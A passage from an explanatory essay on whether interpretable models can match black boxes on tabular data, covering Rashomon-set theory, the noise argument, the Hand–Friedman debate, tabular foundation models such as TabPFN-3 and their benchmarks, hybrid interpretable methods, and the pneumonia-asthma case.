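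None of the lending, bail or clinical comparisons so far contradicts Rudin's remark that she had met no high-stakes problem that needed a black box. But the remark depends on what counts as need. A gain of 0.001 in AUC would hardly matter to a doctor who sees thirty patients a day and can catch a strange prediction by reading the model, but an insurer that prices ten million policies automatically could reasonably choose a black box for it.

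## Why would a simple model predict as well as a complex one?

Rudin and her collaborators have a theory of why careful additive models predict almost as well as black boxes on many tabular datasets. They observe that a dataset often has many models nearly as good as the best one, and that some of these are then likely to be simple. They attribute this abundance of good models to noise in the outcomes.

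### The set of good models

Breiman called this abundance the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give different accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, proposed a way to measure it. Let F be a class of models, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. Let L̂(f) be the average loss of model f on the training data, and f̂ the model in F with the lowest loss. The Rashomon set is

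R(F, θ) = { f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ },

where θ is the margin that the builder will tolerate. If the best tree misclassifies 30 per cent of the training cases and θ is 0.01, the set contains every tree that misclassifies at most 31 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the class that lies in this set:

ratio = volume of R(F, θ) / volume of F.

For a finite class, volume is the number of models, so a ratio of 0.02 means that one model in fifty is nearly as good as the best. For models with continuous weights, the ratio depends on how volume is measured, and a poor choice of measure distorts it. For instance, a linear model that includes age in both years and days can make the same predictions with infinitely many combinations of weights.

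*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) points out that a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability arises only when no accurate model is interpretable. On the FICO credit data, accurate models clearly differ in which features they rely on. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) compared boosted trees, a support vector machine, logistic regression and the two-layer additive model, which were about equally accurate. They scrambled one feature at a time to see how much each model relied on it. Scrambling the external risk estimate raised the loss of the boosted trees by 18 per cent but that of logistic regression by only 2 per cent. Scrambling the share of revolving credit in use raised the loss of logistic regression by 23 per cent and left the additive model's unchanged.

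### The packing argument

Semenova, Rudin and Parr show when such a set must contain simple models. Take a complex class F₂, such as linear models with any weights, and a simple class F₁ inside it, such as scoring systems with a few whole-number points. The distance between two models is a measure of how much their predictions differ. The argument then has four steps:

1. Every good model in F₂ has a simple model from F₁ within some small distance δ.
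2. Fill the Rashomon set of F₂ with as many balls of radius δ as will fit without overlapping. Call their number B.
3. The centre of each ball is a good complex model, so by step 1 the ball also contains a simple model.
4. The balls lie inside the Rashomon set, so these simple models are good too. Since the balls do not overlap, there are at least B of them.

The argument needs several assumptions:

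- The simple models must be spread throughout the complex class. If they all lie in one corner of it, they may miss the good models entirely.
- The loss must change gradually, so that two models at distance δ differ in loss by at most Kδ for some constant K. Otherwise a simple model could be very close to an excellent one and still predict badly.
- The Rashomon set must be large enough to hold balls of radius δ.
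- The loss must be bounded, and the training cases must be independent draws from one fixed population. These conditions let the simple models' training performance carry over to new cases.

Much of the result follows from the first two assumptions. Suppose the best complex model has a loss of 0.30, K is 1 and δ is 0.01. Its simple neighbour then has a loss of at most 0.31, within a margin of 0.01, however few other good models exist. The size of the Rashomon set matters more when simple models are thinly spread. Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with an artificial case in which the simple class is drawn at random from 100,000 complex models. If 1 per cent of the complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough to give a 99 per cent chance of including a model close to the best complex one. If only 0.1 per cent are good, the sample needs 5,156 models. They concede that nobody would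 choose a simple class at random.

They also concede that most of the conditions are hard to check on a real dataset, and suggest an indirect test. An analyst can run several standard algorithms, and if all perform about equally well without overfitting, the Rashomon set is probably large and the harder search for an interpretable model is worth the time. In their experiments, they made the model class steadily larger, for example by allowing deeper trees. On all 52 datasets, the best model's training error fell at first, then levelled off while the Rashomon ratio shrank, because most of the added models were bad. The point where the error levelled off was often a good choice of complexity.

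### From noise to simplicity

The packing argument assumes a large Rashomon set. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) argues that many tabular datasets have one because outcomes such as re-arrest depend partly on events that no column records, for instance whether a released prisoner finds a job. The paper describes four steps that lead from this noise to simple models.

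First, noise makes the loss more variable. Suppose a model is wrong for 10 per cent of people, and the loss is 1 for each mistake and 0 for each correct prediction. The variance of this loss is 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. If 20 per cent of the outcomes are flipped at random, the model becomes wrong for 0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20 = 26 per cent of people, and the variance rises to 0.26 × 0.74 = 0.19.

Second, a more variable loss makes training performance a worse guide to performance on new cases. Let n be the number of training cases and N the number of models whose error on the whole population is close to the best. With probability 1 − q, the true error of each of these models exceeds its training error by at most

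(2/3n) log(N/q) + √((2σ²/n) log(N/q)),

where σ² is the largest variance of the loss among them. With 1,000 training cases, 1,000 good models and q = 0.05, raising the variance from 0.09 to 0.19 increases this limit from 4.9 to 6.8 percentage points. Nobody can compute the limit for a real table, since it depends on the whole population, but it shows which quantities matter.

Third, the analyst notices poor performance on held-out data and switches to a simpler class of models. Semenova and colleagues simulated this step by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation to choose the depth of CART trees. The more noise they added, the shallower the chosen trees became. With boosted trees, more noise led them to choose fewer trees.

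Fourth, a larger share of the simpler class is good. Each extra level of a decision tree increases the number of possible trees, and the number of bad ones grows by a larger factor than the number of good ones. Semenova and colleagues prove this for complete trees on yes-or-no features, assuming that each leaf of a good tree is right by a clear margin and that the table has enough features of little use. They also calculated the share of good models on 19 datasets and found that it fell as the models became more complex. After moving to a simpler class with many good models, the analyst can apply the packing argument again, as evidence that an even simpler one exists.

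Noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set even if the model class stays the same. If the best model is almost perfect, every other good model has to make nearly the same predictions. Semenova and colleagues derive an upper bound on how much good models can disagree on average. With θ at 0.01, the bound is about 13 per cent of cases when the best model's error is 5 per cent, and about 45 per cent when that error is 30 per cent. When they flipped up to a quarter of the outcomes in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

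The researchers acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments. The two parts of the theory also don't fully match, because they use different kinds of loss. The noise proofs for classification count mistakes, so the loss on an example jumps from 0 to 1 when its prediction flips from right to wrong, while the packing theorem needs a loss that changes gradually.

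More importantly, noise alone cannot explain why simple models match black boxes on very large tables. Flipping a share ρ of the outcomes turns an error of e into ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e. If a complex model's true error is 5 points lower than a simple one's, flipping 20 per cent of the outcomes cuts its lead to 3 points. With 1,000 training cases, overfitting could easily erase that lead. With 100,000 cases, however, the limit of 6.8 points falls to 0.6, so the complex model could keep most of its lead. In the heart attack survey of 442,067 people, the EBM nearly matched the best boosted trees, probably because the risk is close to a sum of separate effects.

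### What a one-point lead means

Noise also makes it hard to tell which of two models is better. Suppose the outcome is so noisy that no model can exceed 70 per cent accuracy, and one model reaches that limit. Its measured accuracy on n test cases has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). On 1,000 cases that is 1.4 percentage points, so the measured accuracy will usually fall between about 67 and 73 per cent. On 7,000 cases, roughly the whole Broward County file, the standard error is 0.55 points and the range is about 69 to 71 per cent.

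If two teams test their models on separate samples of 1,000 people, the difference between the two accuracies has a standard error of about 2 points, so a one-point lead means almost nothing. With samples of 7,000, the standard error is still 0.8 points, so a one-point lead could easily be luck.

A paired test, which runs both models on the same people, is more precise because only the cases on which they disagree affect the comparison. Suppose they disagree on 10 per cent of cases. Among 1,000 people, a one-point lead then means that the better model was right in 55 of the 100 disagreements and the other in 45. If the models were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur by chance more than a third of the time. Among 7,000 people, the same lead is a split of 385 to 315, and one at least that uneven would occur by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. A one-point lead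 on noisy tabular data can therefore be real, but showing it takes a paired comparison on thousands of test cases.

Many published improvements were smaller than this. Rudin recalls papers full of tables of tiny ones, and she suspects that some came from preparing the data differently for different methods or from rerunning an experiment until it gave the desired result.

### Noisy and non-noisy problems

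Rudin concludes that prediction problems fall into two kinds that need different methods. In a non-noisy problem, the features determine the outcome, so the right label for a photograph of a chair is always "chair". In a noisy problem, people with identical records can have different outcomes, because one of them loses a job and defaults on a loan. She counts image recognition and language as non-noisy, and re-arrest, lending and much of medicine as noisy. Neural networks dominate the non-noisy problems, but she writes that they "haven't made a dent" in many noisy ones "because they can't".

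Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), had seen this pattern by 2001. Rudin recounts that all of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 features performed equally well on test data. His readable scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 weights. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's method was an exception.

Some problems do not fit the division neatly. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, which has little noise. Almost any method does well on it, because the different digits are far enough apart for many kinds of model to separate them. Developers train language models to predict the next word, which is a noisy problem because the same opening words can continue in many ways. Yet large neural networks are far better at it than simple models, because the predictable part of language is very complicated and there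 is enough text for the networks to learn it. Rudin's "can't" therefore holds only if the predictable part of the outcome is fairly simple or the data are limited.

The theory also explains why imitating a black box is harder than replacing it. A trained black box is a complicated formula that produces its predictions without noise, and very few models fit such outputs well. Rudin and colleagues therefore expect a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy in reproducing those predictions, even on a dataset where a simple model trained on the real outcomes would be just as accurate as the black box.

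### Was progress in classifiers an illusion?

In *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), the statistician David Hand had argued for simple models on other grounds. He wrote that newer classifiers gain little over old ones, and that practical problems often outweigh that gain. He took ten datasets at random from a collection of published results. For each, he compared the lowest error anyone had reported with the error of linear discriminant analysis, a method from 1936 that separates classes by a weighted sum of the features. Taking the error from always guessing the most common class as a baseline, he then calculated the old method's improvement as a share of the best method's. On a diabetes dataset, guessing gave an error of 35.0 per cent, the linear method 22.1 and the best method 19.8. The linear method thus achieved 12.9 of a possible 15.2 points, or 85 per cent,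 the lowest share of the ten. The table shows five of the datasets and adds the ratio of the two methods' errors.

| Dataset | Guessing: error | Linear method: error | Best method: error | Share of possible gain | Linear error ÷ best error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image segments | 76.0% | 8.3% | 1.4% | 91% | 5.9 |
| Satellite images | 75.8% | 16.0% | 8.5% | 89% | 1.9 |
| Vehicle outlines | 75.0% | 21.6% | 14.5% | 88% | 1.5 |
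| Diabetes | 35.0% | 22.1% | 19.8% | 85% | 1.1 |
| Heart disease | 56.0% | 14.1% | 14.1% | 100% | 1.0 |

Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, objected to Hand's measure. He had helped create CART and invented gradient boosting, so he was partly defending his own work. He noted that on more than half of the ten datasets, the linear method made at least 45 per cent more errors than the best method. If a machine that reads zip codes makes twice as many mistakes, the post office pays twice as much to redirect the mail. Hand's measure and Friedman's differ most on the image segment data, where the best method has close to zero error. On the diabetes and heart disease data, the linear method did about as well as the best one by either measure, as one would expect from Rudin's division.

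Hand also described what he called the flat maximum effect, which is one reason many different models can score alike. When features are strongly correlated, their exact weights hardly matter. For example, if every pair among ten standardised features has a correlation of 0.9, then any weighted sum of them with non-negative weights has a correlation of at least 0.91 with their unweighted sum.

His most practical argument concerned change over time. He had records of 92,258 people who took out two-year personal loans from a British bank between 1993 and 1997. He trained a linear model and a decision tree on half of the first 5,000 customers and tested them on later ones. The tree began with a lower cost of errors, but its lead had faded by about the 40,000th customer, because it had captured finer details of the early customers and those details changed first. The bank has to wait two years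 to learn who repaid, so it could not have used either model until around the time the tree's lead had faded.

Gayler, who worked in credit scoring, supported Hand in *Comment* (2006). He reported that researchers regularly propose new methods to lenders, who rarely adopt them even though a better score would be worth a great deal. The oldest data behind a credit score are often three years old when a lender starts using the score, which may then stay in use for three years or more. Since many models fit about equally well, a lender can choose one that is less sensitive to changes over that time.

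Friedman agreed that populations change but did not think this was a reason to prefer older methods. Modern methods have a setting that controls how closely they fit the training data, and an analyst who expects change can turn it down. Hand (2006), in *Rejoinder*, replied that this helps only if the analyst knows how far to turn it. He agreed that newer methods were substantial advances. He attributed part of the disagreement to experience, since he had worked on credit and fraud while Friedman had in mind science and engineering, where the underlying laws are more stable.

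Two other replies showed that extra complexity does not always bring diminishing returns. Holte (2006), in *Elaboration on Two Points*, compared one-question and two-question decision trees on 15 datasets. On heart disease, one question raised accuracy from 54.5 to 70.9 per cent, and a second lowered it to 67.1. But on chess endgames, where the position determines the result, one question raised accuracy from 52.2 to 66.1 per cent, and a second raised it to 86.9. Stine (2006), in *Comment*, constructed an example with four equally useful features. The first explains 3 per cent of the variation in the outcome, the first two explain 11 per cent, the first three 24 per cent and all four 100 per cent.

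### Finding the simple model

Stine's example also shows why a good simple model can be hard to find. The perfect formula is the sum of the four features, but an analyst who adds one feature at a time and stops when the gain looks small would never reach it. The packing argument proves that good simple models exist but doesn't identify them, and finding one is NP-hard for many kinds of model. Rudin and colleagues report that CART rarely finds a tree in the Rashomon set, even after many runs on different parts of the data. An analyst who tried only CART would wrongly conclude that the table had no good small tree.

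Newer algorithms have reduced this problem for small models. TreeFARMS lists every sparse decision tree whose penalised error is close to the best, and on the COMPAS data it found 1,365. Similar programs exist for scoring systems and sparse GAMs, and *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (2026) presents a more efficient method for trees. On the FICO data, GOSDT found a seven-leaf tree in 8.1 seconds. Its test accuracy was about 72 per cent, close to that of the black boxes.

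Boner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Using Noise to Infer Aspects of Simplicity Without Learning*, asked how much simpler models can become at a given level of noise. On eight datasets about lending and recidivism, they found that trees with four to ten leaves matched the accuracy of black boxes. This is compatible with the tests in which very small models lost some AUC, because accuracy and AUC measure different things. As Friedman observed in his reply to Hand, a model can have nearly the lowest possible error rate and still estimate probabilities badly, because the error rate depends only on which outcome the model gives the higher probability. A tree with five leaves gives at most five different risk estimates, which may be enough to decide whether each applicant is more likely to repay or default, but not to rank ten thousand applicants.

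### Noise depends on the columns

Whether a problem is noisy also depends on what the data include. An outcome that looks random given only a person's age and prior arrests may be much easier to predict with more measurements. Hand suggested in his rejoinder that adding well-chosen features usually improves predictions more than changing the classifier does. In credit scoring, added features cannot capture everything that determines a default because, as Gayler notes, some of it, such as later changes in the economy, has not happened when the customer applies.

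Elsewhere the data can improve. If a hospital adds hourly laboratory results, or a bank adds each customer's daily transactions, part of what used to be noise becomes predictable. The new features may help simple and complex models equally. But if they matter mainly in combination, an additive model will miss some of what they add. Stine reports that in his own work on bankruptcy, a regression without interactions between features was much worse at predicting who would go bankrupt. A simple model that matches every black box on the current data may therefore fall behind when new features are added.

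## Have foundation models for tables changed the answer?

Most of the comparisons so far used gradient-boosted trees as the black box. That was a fair choice until about 2025, because neural networks usually predicted no better than boosted trees on tables and often did worse. In 2022 Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux published *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?* Grinsztajn and Varoquaux have since helped build networks that often beat the trees.

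Tabular foundation models are neural networks that learn from many tables in advance and then predict on a new one without retraining. According to *TabPFN-3* (2026), a technical report from Prior Labs, which develops such models, they have replaced boosted trees as the strongest predictors on standard benchmarks of small and medium-sized tables. A readable model that matches boosted trees may therefore no longer match the best black box.

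### How a network predicts on a table it has never seen

An ordinary neural network starts from nothing on each new table, and a few thousand patients are often too few to teach it much. A foundation model does most of its learning beforehand. The networks in the TabPFN series learn from artificial tables, in a cycle of four steps:

1. A program invents random causal rules that link some made-up columns, and draws a table from them.
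2. It hides the outcomes of some of the rows.
3. The network receives the other rows with their outcomes, and predicts the hidden ones.
4. The training procedure adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average of −log q(y | x, D).

Here D is the set of rows with visible outcomes, x is a row whose outcome is hidden, y is its true outcome, and q is the probability that the network gave to y. The loss is 0.22 if the network gave the true outcome a probability of 0.8, and 2.30 if it gave a probability of 0.1. After training on millions of tables, the network has learned a general procedure for making predictions from a set of rows. The procedure approximates Bayesian inference, which weights each possible explanation of the data by how plausible it is and how well it fits.

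The weights then stay fixed. To get a prediction, a hospital gives the network the records of its past patients, including their outcomes, along with the new patient's record. The network processes them in a single pass and returns a probability. This is in-context learning, which also lets a language model pick up a pattern from a few examples in a prompt.

TabPFN-3 makes a prediction in three stages. It first processes each column separately to capture how the values are distributed. It then condenses each row into a fixed-length list of numbers. Finally, it compares the new row with the past ones and gives each past row a weight. For a yes-or-no outcome, the predicted probability is a weighted average of the past outcomes. If three past patients had weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first and third died, the predicted risk of death would be 0.7. Anyone can check that sum, but the weights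 come from a network with 53 million parameters, so the model is still a black box.

### From TabPFN to its successors

The first TabPFN worked only on about a thousand rows of clean numerical data. Version 2, published in 2025, handled 10,000 rows and could also process categories, missing values and outliers. Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, describes it as the first tabular foundation model to outperform tuned boosted trees on standard benchmarks. Version 2.5 extended the range to 100,000 rows and matched combinations of models tuned for four hours. TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, accepts a million rows if the table has no more than 200 features. In Prior Labs' own tests, it beat boosted trees tuned for eight hours on tables up to that size.

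TabPFN-3 already has a strong rival in TabFM, a newer network with about 1.6 billion parameters. In *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow*, Cannistraci and Vogt (2026) compared eight foundation models on a large collection of classification datasets, entering each model both in full and with half of its layers replaced. TabFM had the best average rank of the 16 entries, at 2.3. The full versions of TabICL and TabPFN-3 averaged 3.9 and 5.5. The order might change under normal conditions, because Cannistraci and Vogt gave each network at most 3,000 past rows and mostly switched off the usual averaging over several passes.

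The main finding was that these networks are much deeper than they need to be. Replacing half of a network's layers with a single linear formula reduced the median AUC by at most 0.002. Losing 23 of its 24 main layers lowered TabPFN-3's AUC by 0.009 on one set of hospital records. The smaller network needs less computation but is no easier to interpret, because the formula works on hundreds of unnamed internal numbers.

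### What a lead on the leaderboard means

Most claims about the best tabular model now refer to TabArena, a benchmark with a public leaderboard. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51, removing duplicates, tables made from images, artificial tasks and datasets with faulty preparation, among others. Each remaining table has 500 to 250,000 training rows. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, then combined the best of these. With that much tuning, the best ordinary neural networks equalled or beat boosted trees, while foundation models without any tuning led on small tables.

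TabArena ranks models by Elo rating, a system best known from chess. Two models "play" each other on every dataset, and the one with the better score wins. A gap in ratings corresponds to an expected win rate:

win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400)).

A model that leads another by 100 points beats it 64 per cent of the time, and a model that leads by 400 points wins 91 per cent of the time. Prior Labs reports that the paid version of TabPFN-3, which spends extra computation on each table, leads every model outside the TabPFN family by more than 200 points. That corresponds to a win rate of at least 76 per cent.

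The rating counts wins regardless of their size. Suppose model A beats model B by 0.001 AUC on nine tables and loses by 0.05 on the tenth. A's 90 per cent win rate gives it a lead of about 380 points, even though its average AUC is 0.004 lower than B's.

Actual differences in AUC are often small. On 38 classification datasets from TabArena, Cannistraci and Vogt found an average AUC of 0.867 for TabFM, 0.863 for TabICL, 0.861 for TabPFN-3 and 0.860 for tuned XGBoost. The differences were larger on another 25 datasets with 3,400 to 940,000 rows, where TabFM led XGBoost by 0.019 and TabPFN-3 trailed it by 0.015. A bank that reads only the leaderboard can't tell how many bad loans the top model would prevent.

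### Where readable models stand now

TabArena's original 16 models included EBMs and linear models, but Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026) make the most direct recent comparison with foundation models, in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*. They measured accuracy on four collections of classification datasets, two of them drawn from TabArena and its successor, BeyondArena. In the table, TabICLv2 is a foundation model whose design TabPFN-3 partly follows, and CatBoost is a form of boosted trees.

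| Collection | Datasets | TabICLv2 | CatBoost | EBM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 69 | 87.2% | 84.9% | 84.0% | 76.4% |
| TabArena-Lite | 38 | 88.0% | 86.6% | 86.5% | 80.6% |
| TALENT | 181 | 83.0% | 79.9% | 77.9% | 73.8% |
| BeyondArena | 98 | 83.9% | 82.4% | 82.5% | 78.0% |

EBMs were within 0.1 points of CatBoost on two of the four collections, as the earlier comparisons would suggest. But they trailed TabICLv2 on all four, by 1.4 to 5.1 points, and logistic regression trailed it by 5.9 to 10.8. So the foundation model has a lead over interpretable models that boosted trees mostly did not have.

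The test conditions suited the foundation model. Eisenberg and colleagues limited every model to 1,600 training rows, and knowledge from other tables helps most when a table is small. The collections also include outcomes that are almost fully predictable, which favour flexible models. On the heart attack survey, which was noisy and very large, the best pretrained network barely beat the EBM.

Readable models fell further behind when predicting a quantity. On 119 such datasets, the average error was 0.48 of the outcome's standard deviation for TabICLv2, 0.54 for CatBoost, 0.60 for EBMs and 0.70 for a linear model. This fits the earlier evidence that black boxes can have a larger advantage in regression.

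### Large tables, later dates and unfamiliar hospitals

The original TabArena left out much of what makes high-stakes prediction hard. Erickson and colleagues kept only tables whose rows can fairly be split at random into training and test sets. That excludes problems in which a model must predict later events or work on groups of people absent from its training data. They also dropped datasets that raised obvious ethical concerns, a rule that might exclude arrest records like those from Broward County.

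The right split depends on how people will use the model. An investigator who looks for fraud among last year's payments can test on a random sample of them. A bank that wants to block future fraud has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones, or it will overestimate how well the model works. A hospital that buys a model trained elsewhere needs it tested on hospitals that were not in the training data.

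*Beyond IID* (2026) introduced BeyondArena to cover such cases, and TabArena has since added rankings for them to its public leaderboard. BeyondArena contains 142 datasets chosen from 1,128, with up to a million training rows. *Beyond IID* compared three foundation models with eight other methods. At least one foundation model was significantly better than every other method on half of the datasets, and matched the best of them on another fifth. The foundation models clearly lost on the remaining 42.

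The foundation models did badly on tables that involved time, but mainly because those tables were large. More than half of the time-dependent datasets had over 100,000 training rows, compared with 8 per cent of the others. After allowing for size, *Beyond IID* found that only two properties still predicted poor results: more than 100,000 rows and a test on unfamiliar groups. It also tested TabPFN-3 on the largest tables, where the model fell far behind the traditional methods. This conflicts with Prior Labs' claim of success up to a million rows. The two tests used different tables, and Prior Labs limits its claim to 200 features, but *Beyond IID* is more persuasive on this point because four of its authors are affiliated with Prior Labs.

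The result on unfamiliar groups is less certain. The researchers prepared the grouped data the same way for every model, but one foundation model, TabPFN-2.6, did substantially better without that preparation. They also did not fine-tune any foundation models.

None of this shows that readable models win on large or grouped data. The methods that beat the foundation models, boosted trees and conventional neural networks, are also black boxes, and BeyondArena did not test EBMs.

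### Clinical tables

Medical data follow a similar pattern. *Retrieval-aligned Tabular Foundation Models Enable Robust Clinical Risk Prediction* (2026) compared logistic regression with TabPFN v2 on nine public medical classification tables. On eight of them, the two models' AUCs differed by no more than 0.016, and logistic regression was slightly ahead on two of those eight. On the ninth, a kidney disease table, TabPFN scored 0.818 and logistic regression 0.688.

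The kidney table has only 76 patients, so that difference is weak evidence. If a fifth of them were in the test set, there would be about 56 pairs of one patient with the outcome and one without, and the difference would amount to seven of those pairs. Other models' scores on this table ranged from 0.500 to 0.998.

Three of the nine tables have more than 100,000 rows. On two of these, the best boosted trees beat both logistic regression and TabPFN by 0.04 to 0.06. On the third, which has only four features, XGBoost, logistic regression and TabPFN were within 0.005 of one another.

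The same study also predicted infections in intensive care. On records from eICU, a database covering many American hospitals, logistic regression beat TabPFN by 0.940 to 0.821 for sepsis and by 0.922 to 0.641 for urinary infections. These tables have over 120,000 rows and 655 features, which exceeds the 10,000 rows and 500 features that TabPFN v2 was built for. The results only weakly support readable models. XGBoost reached 0.983 for sepsis, and its area under the precision-recall curve was 0.764, compared with 0.577 for logistic regression. A regression with hundreds of weights is also hard for a doctor to read.

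The foundation models' weakness on such records may be fixable. The researchers developed a method that learns which past patients are relevant to each new one and gives the network only those. For sepsis, it raised the AUC of another foundation model, TabDPT, from 0.961 to 0.990, higher than XGBoost's.

Cannistraci and Vogt also tested intensive care records. Tuned XGBoost beat TabPFN-3 by 0.819 to 0.792 on MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, and by 0.792 to 0.759 on eICU. But they trained XGBoost on about 18,000 and 20,000 cases and gave TabPFN-3 only 3,000. On two small tables, with 768 and 270 patients, TabPFN-3 was ahead by about 0.015. A hospital with a few hundred records therefore has more to gain from a foundation model than one with a hundred thousand.

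### Using the opaque network to fit a readable rule

Some researchers try to keep the foundation model's accuracy while making the final step readable. A single simple model usually copies a black box badly, so TICL³, the method that Eisenberg and colleagues propose, fits a new linear rule for every case:

1. TabICLv2 predicts the outcome of each training row without seeing that row's own outcome.
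2. A linear model, with a penalty that pushes many of its weights to zero, learns to imitate these predictions across the whole table.
3. For a new person, the method finds the 400 training rows that TabICLv2's internal numbers place closest to that person.
4. A second linear model learns to correct the first one's errors on those rows, and the closest rows count most.
5. The method adds the weights of the two models together and uses the sum to predict.

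The resulting score is

score = baseline + Σⱼ (Pⱼ + Dⱼ)(zⱼ − average of zⱼ),

where zⱼ is the person's value for feature j, Pⱼ is the shared weight and Dⱼ is the correction for this person. Suppose the baseline is 0.20, the shared weight for age is 0.004 per year and the correction is 0.002. A patient 20 years older than average gets 0.12 for age. If a blood test contributes −0.05 and nothing else matters, the score is 0.27. The method then cuts off any score below 0 or above 1 and rescales the scores of all the classes to add up to 1.

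Across the four collections in the table, which contain 386 datasets, TICL³ trailed TabICLv2 by an average of 1.1 percentage points and beat CatBoost on 266 of them. It was more accurate than EBMs on every collection.

Users can inspect the arithmetic of each prediction, but not how the weights were chosen. The contributions do not show why the network treated those 400 people as similar, or how a feature influenced that choice. A feature with a weight of zero may still have changed the prediction by affecting which neighbours were selected. A small change in a person's record can also change the neighbours, and therefore the rule.

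These hidden steps greatly improve accuracy. On ten datasets, the shared linear model alone was right 76.1 per cent of the time, and the personal corrections raised this to 89.9 per cent. A faster version of TICL³ combines rules fitted in advance for different regions of the data. It was almost as accurate, but on real data it gave every feature a weight of zero in 43.8 per cent of its explanations. In those cases, the prediction depended entirely on the network's opaque measure of similarity.

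TICL³ also gives a court or regulator no single rule to approve. It may weight the same prior offence differently for two defendants, for reasons that lie inside the network. By contrast, a lawyer can read the three-rule list for re-arrest and see how that model treats everyone.

Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, explain predictions by past cases instead of features. Their method, KernelICL, replaces the last part of TabICL with an explicit weighted average of past outcomes. In one version, the 20 nearest cases count equally, so if the cases are borrowers and 14 of them repaid, the predicted chance of repayment is 70 per cent. In another, a case's weight falls smoothly with its distance from the new case. The user can look up which cases mattered, and the method reports roughly how many. A loan officer or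 doctor who already reasons from similar cases may find this natural.

The meaning of "similar" stays opaque, because the network compares cases in its own internal space, where two borrowers may be close even if they look quite different on paper. TabPFN-3 also ends with a weighted average of past outcomes, which shows that this form explains little on its own. KernelICL's advantage is that it treats old and new cases alike, so its weights can reflect a real distance between them.

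The evidence on KernelICL's accuracy conflicts. Miftachov and colleagues report performance on par with existing foundation models on 55 datasets. In Eisenberg and colleagues' tests, the version with smoothly falling weights trailed TabICLv2 by 0.5 to 4.6 points, depending on the collection, a larger loss than TICL³'s. However, Eisenberg and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method, and KernelICL builds on an earlier TabICL, which may account for part of the gap.

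A third method, GAMformer, leaves less hidden. Miftachov and colleagues describe it as a 2024 model that uses a pretrained network to produce the curves of a GAM in a single pass. The network is opaque, but the finished curves are as readable as an EBM's. The model still has the usual limits of a GAM built from one-feature curves.

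## Does interpretability make a model safer to use?

A hospital that chooses an EBM over a foundation model for a small tabular dataset may now give up a point or more of accuracy, so it needs to know what it gets in return. Advocates of readable models usually answer that these models are safer. That could mean that builders find faults before anyone relies on the model, that people can contest its decisions, or that its form guarantees some of its behaviour. The evidence for these benefits varies a great deal.

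The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that researchers use "interpretability" for several distinct properties, often without specifying which. A person may be able to work through an entire model by hand, as with the three-rule list for re-arrest, or understand only one part at a time, as with a large EBM. They may also understand how a training procedure works without being able to follow the model it produces. A model that is easy for its builder to check may therefore still be hard to use at a bedside.

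### Finding faults before deployment

The best-known case is a mid-1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. A less accurate method produced if-then rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

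The rule accurately described the records. Doctors usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that their death rate was below average. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home, without the treatment that kept their death rate low.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, for instance by removing the asthma column, but they worried that the networks might contain similar patterns nobody had thought of. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received extra care, a network might recommend sending them home too. The researchers therefore used logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could correct this by changing the weight.

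Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with some two-feature terms on one of the project's datasets, which covers 14,199 patients. It had an AUC of 0.857, slightly above a boosting method at 0.849 and a random forest at 0.846. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death. So did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care. The rules from the 1990s had not exposed the chest pain problem because none of them concerned chest pain, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. A readable model can therefore fail to reveal problems that a black box learns from the same data.

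Doctors can repair such a GAM by deleting or redrawing the asthma term. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to −1.5 and asthma contributes −0.4. The total, −1.9, corresponds to a 13 per cent risk of death. Changing the asthma term to +0.4 raises the total to −1.1 and the risk to 25 per cent. Doctors can't work out from the records how large the new value should be, because the records mainly show how asthmatics fare with intensive care. Editing the finished model is more reliable than deleting the asthma column and retraining, because the retrained model could learn part of the same effect from related columns such as wheezing.

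Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault. Caruana (2022) points out in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* that a model scores better on the test set if it has learned the asthma pattern. The test patients had received the same special care as the training patients. The unrepaired model suits an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care, but not a doctor deciding who needs that care. A black box with a higher AUC could therefore be more dangerous.

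The case is limited as evidence because nobody used the neural networks to send patients home, so the harm is hypothetical, and the researchers inferred that the networks had learned the asthma pattern without confirming it. A hospital could also use a readable model to find faults and then deploy a corrected black box, but the black box might still have faults that the readable model did not share.

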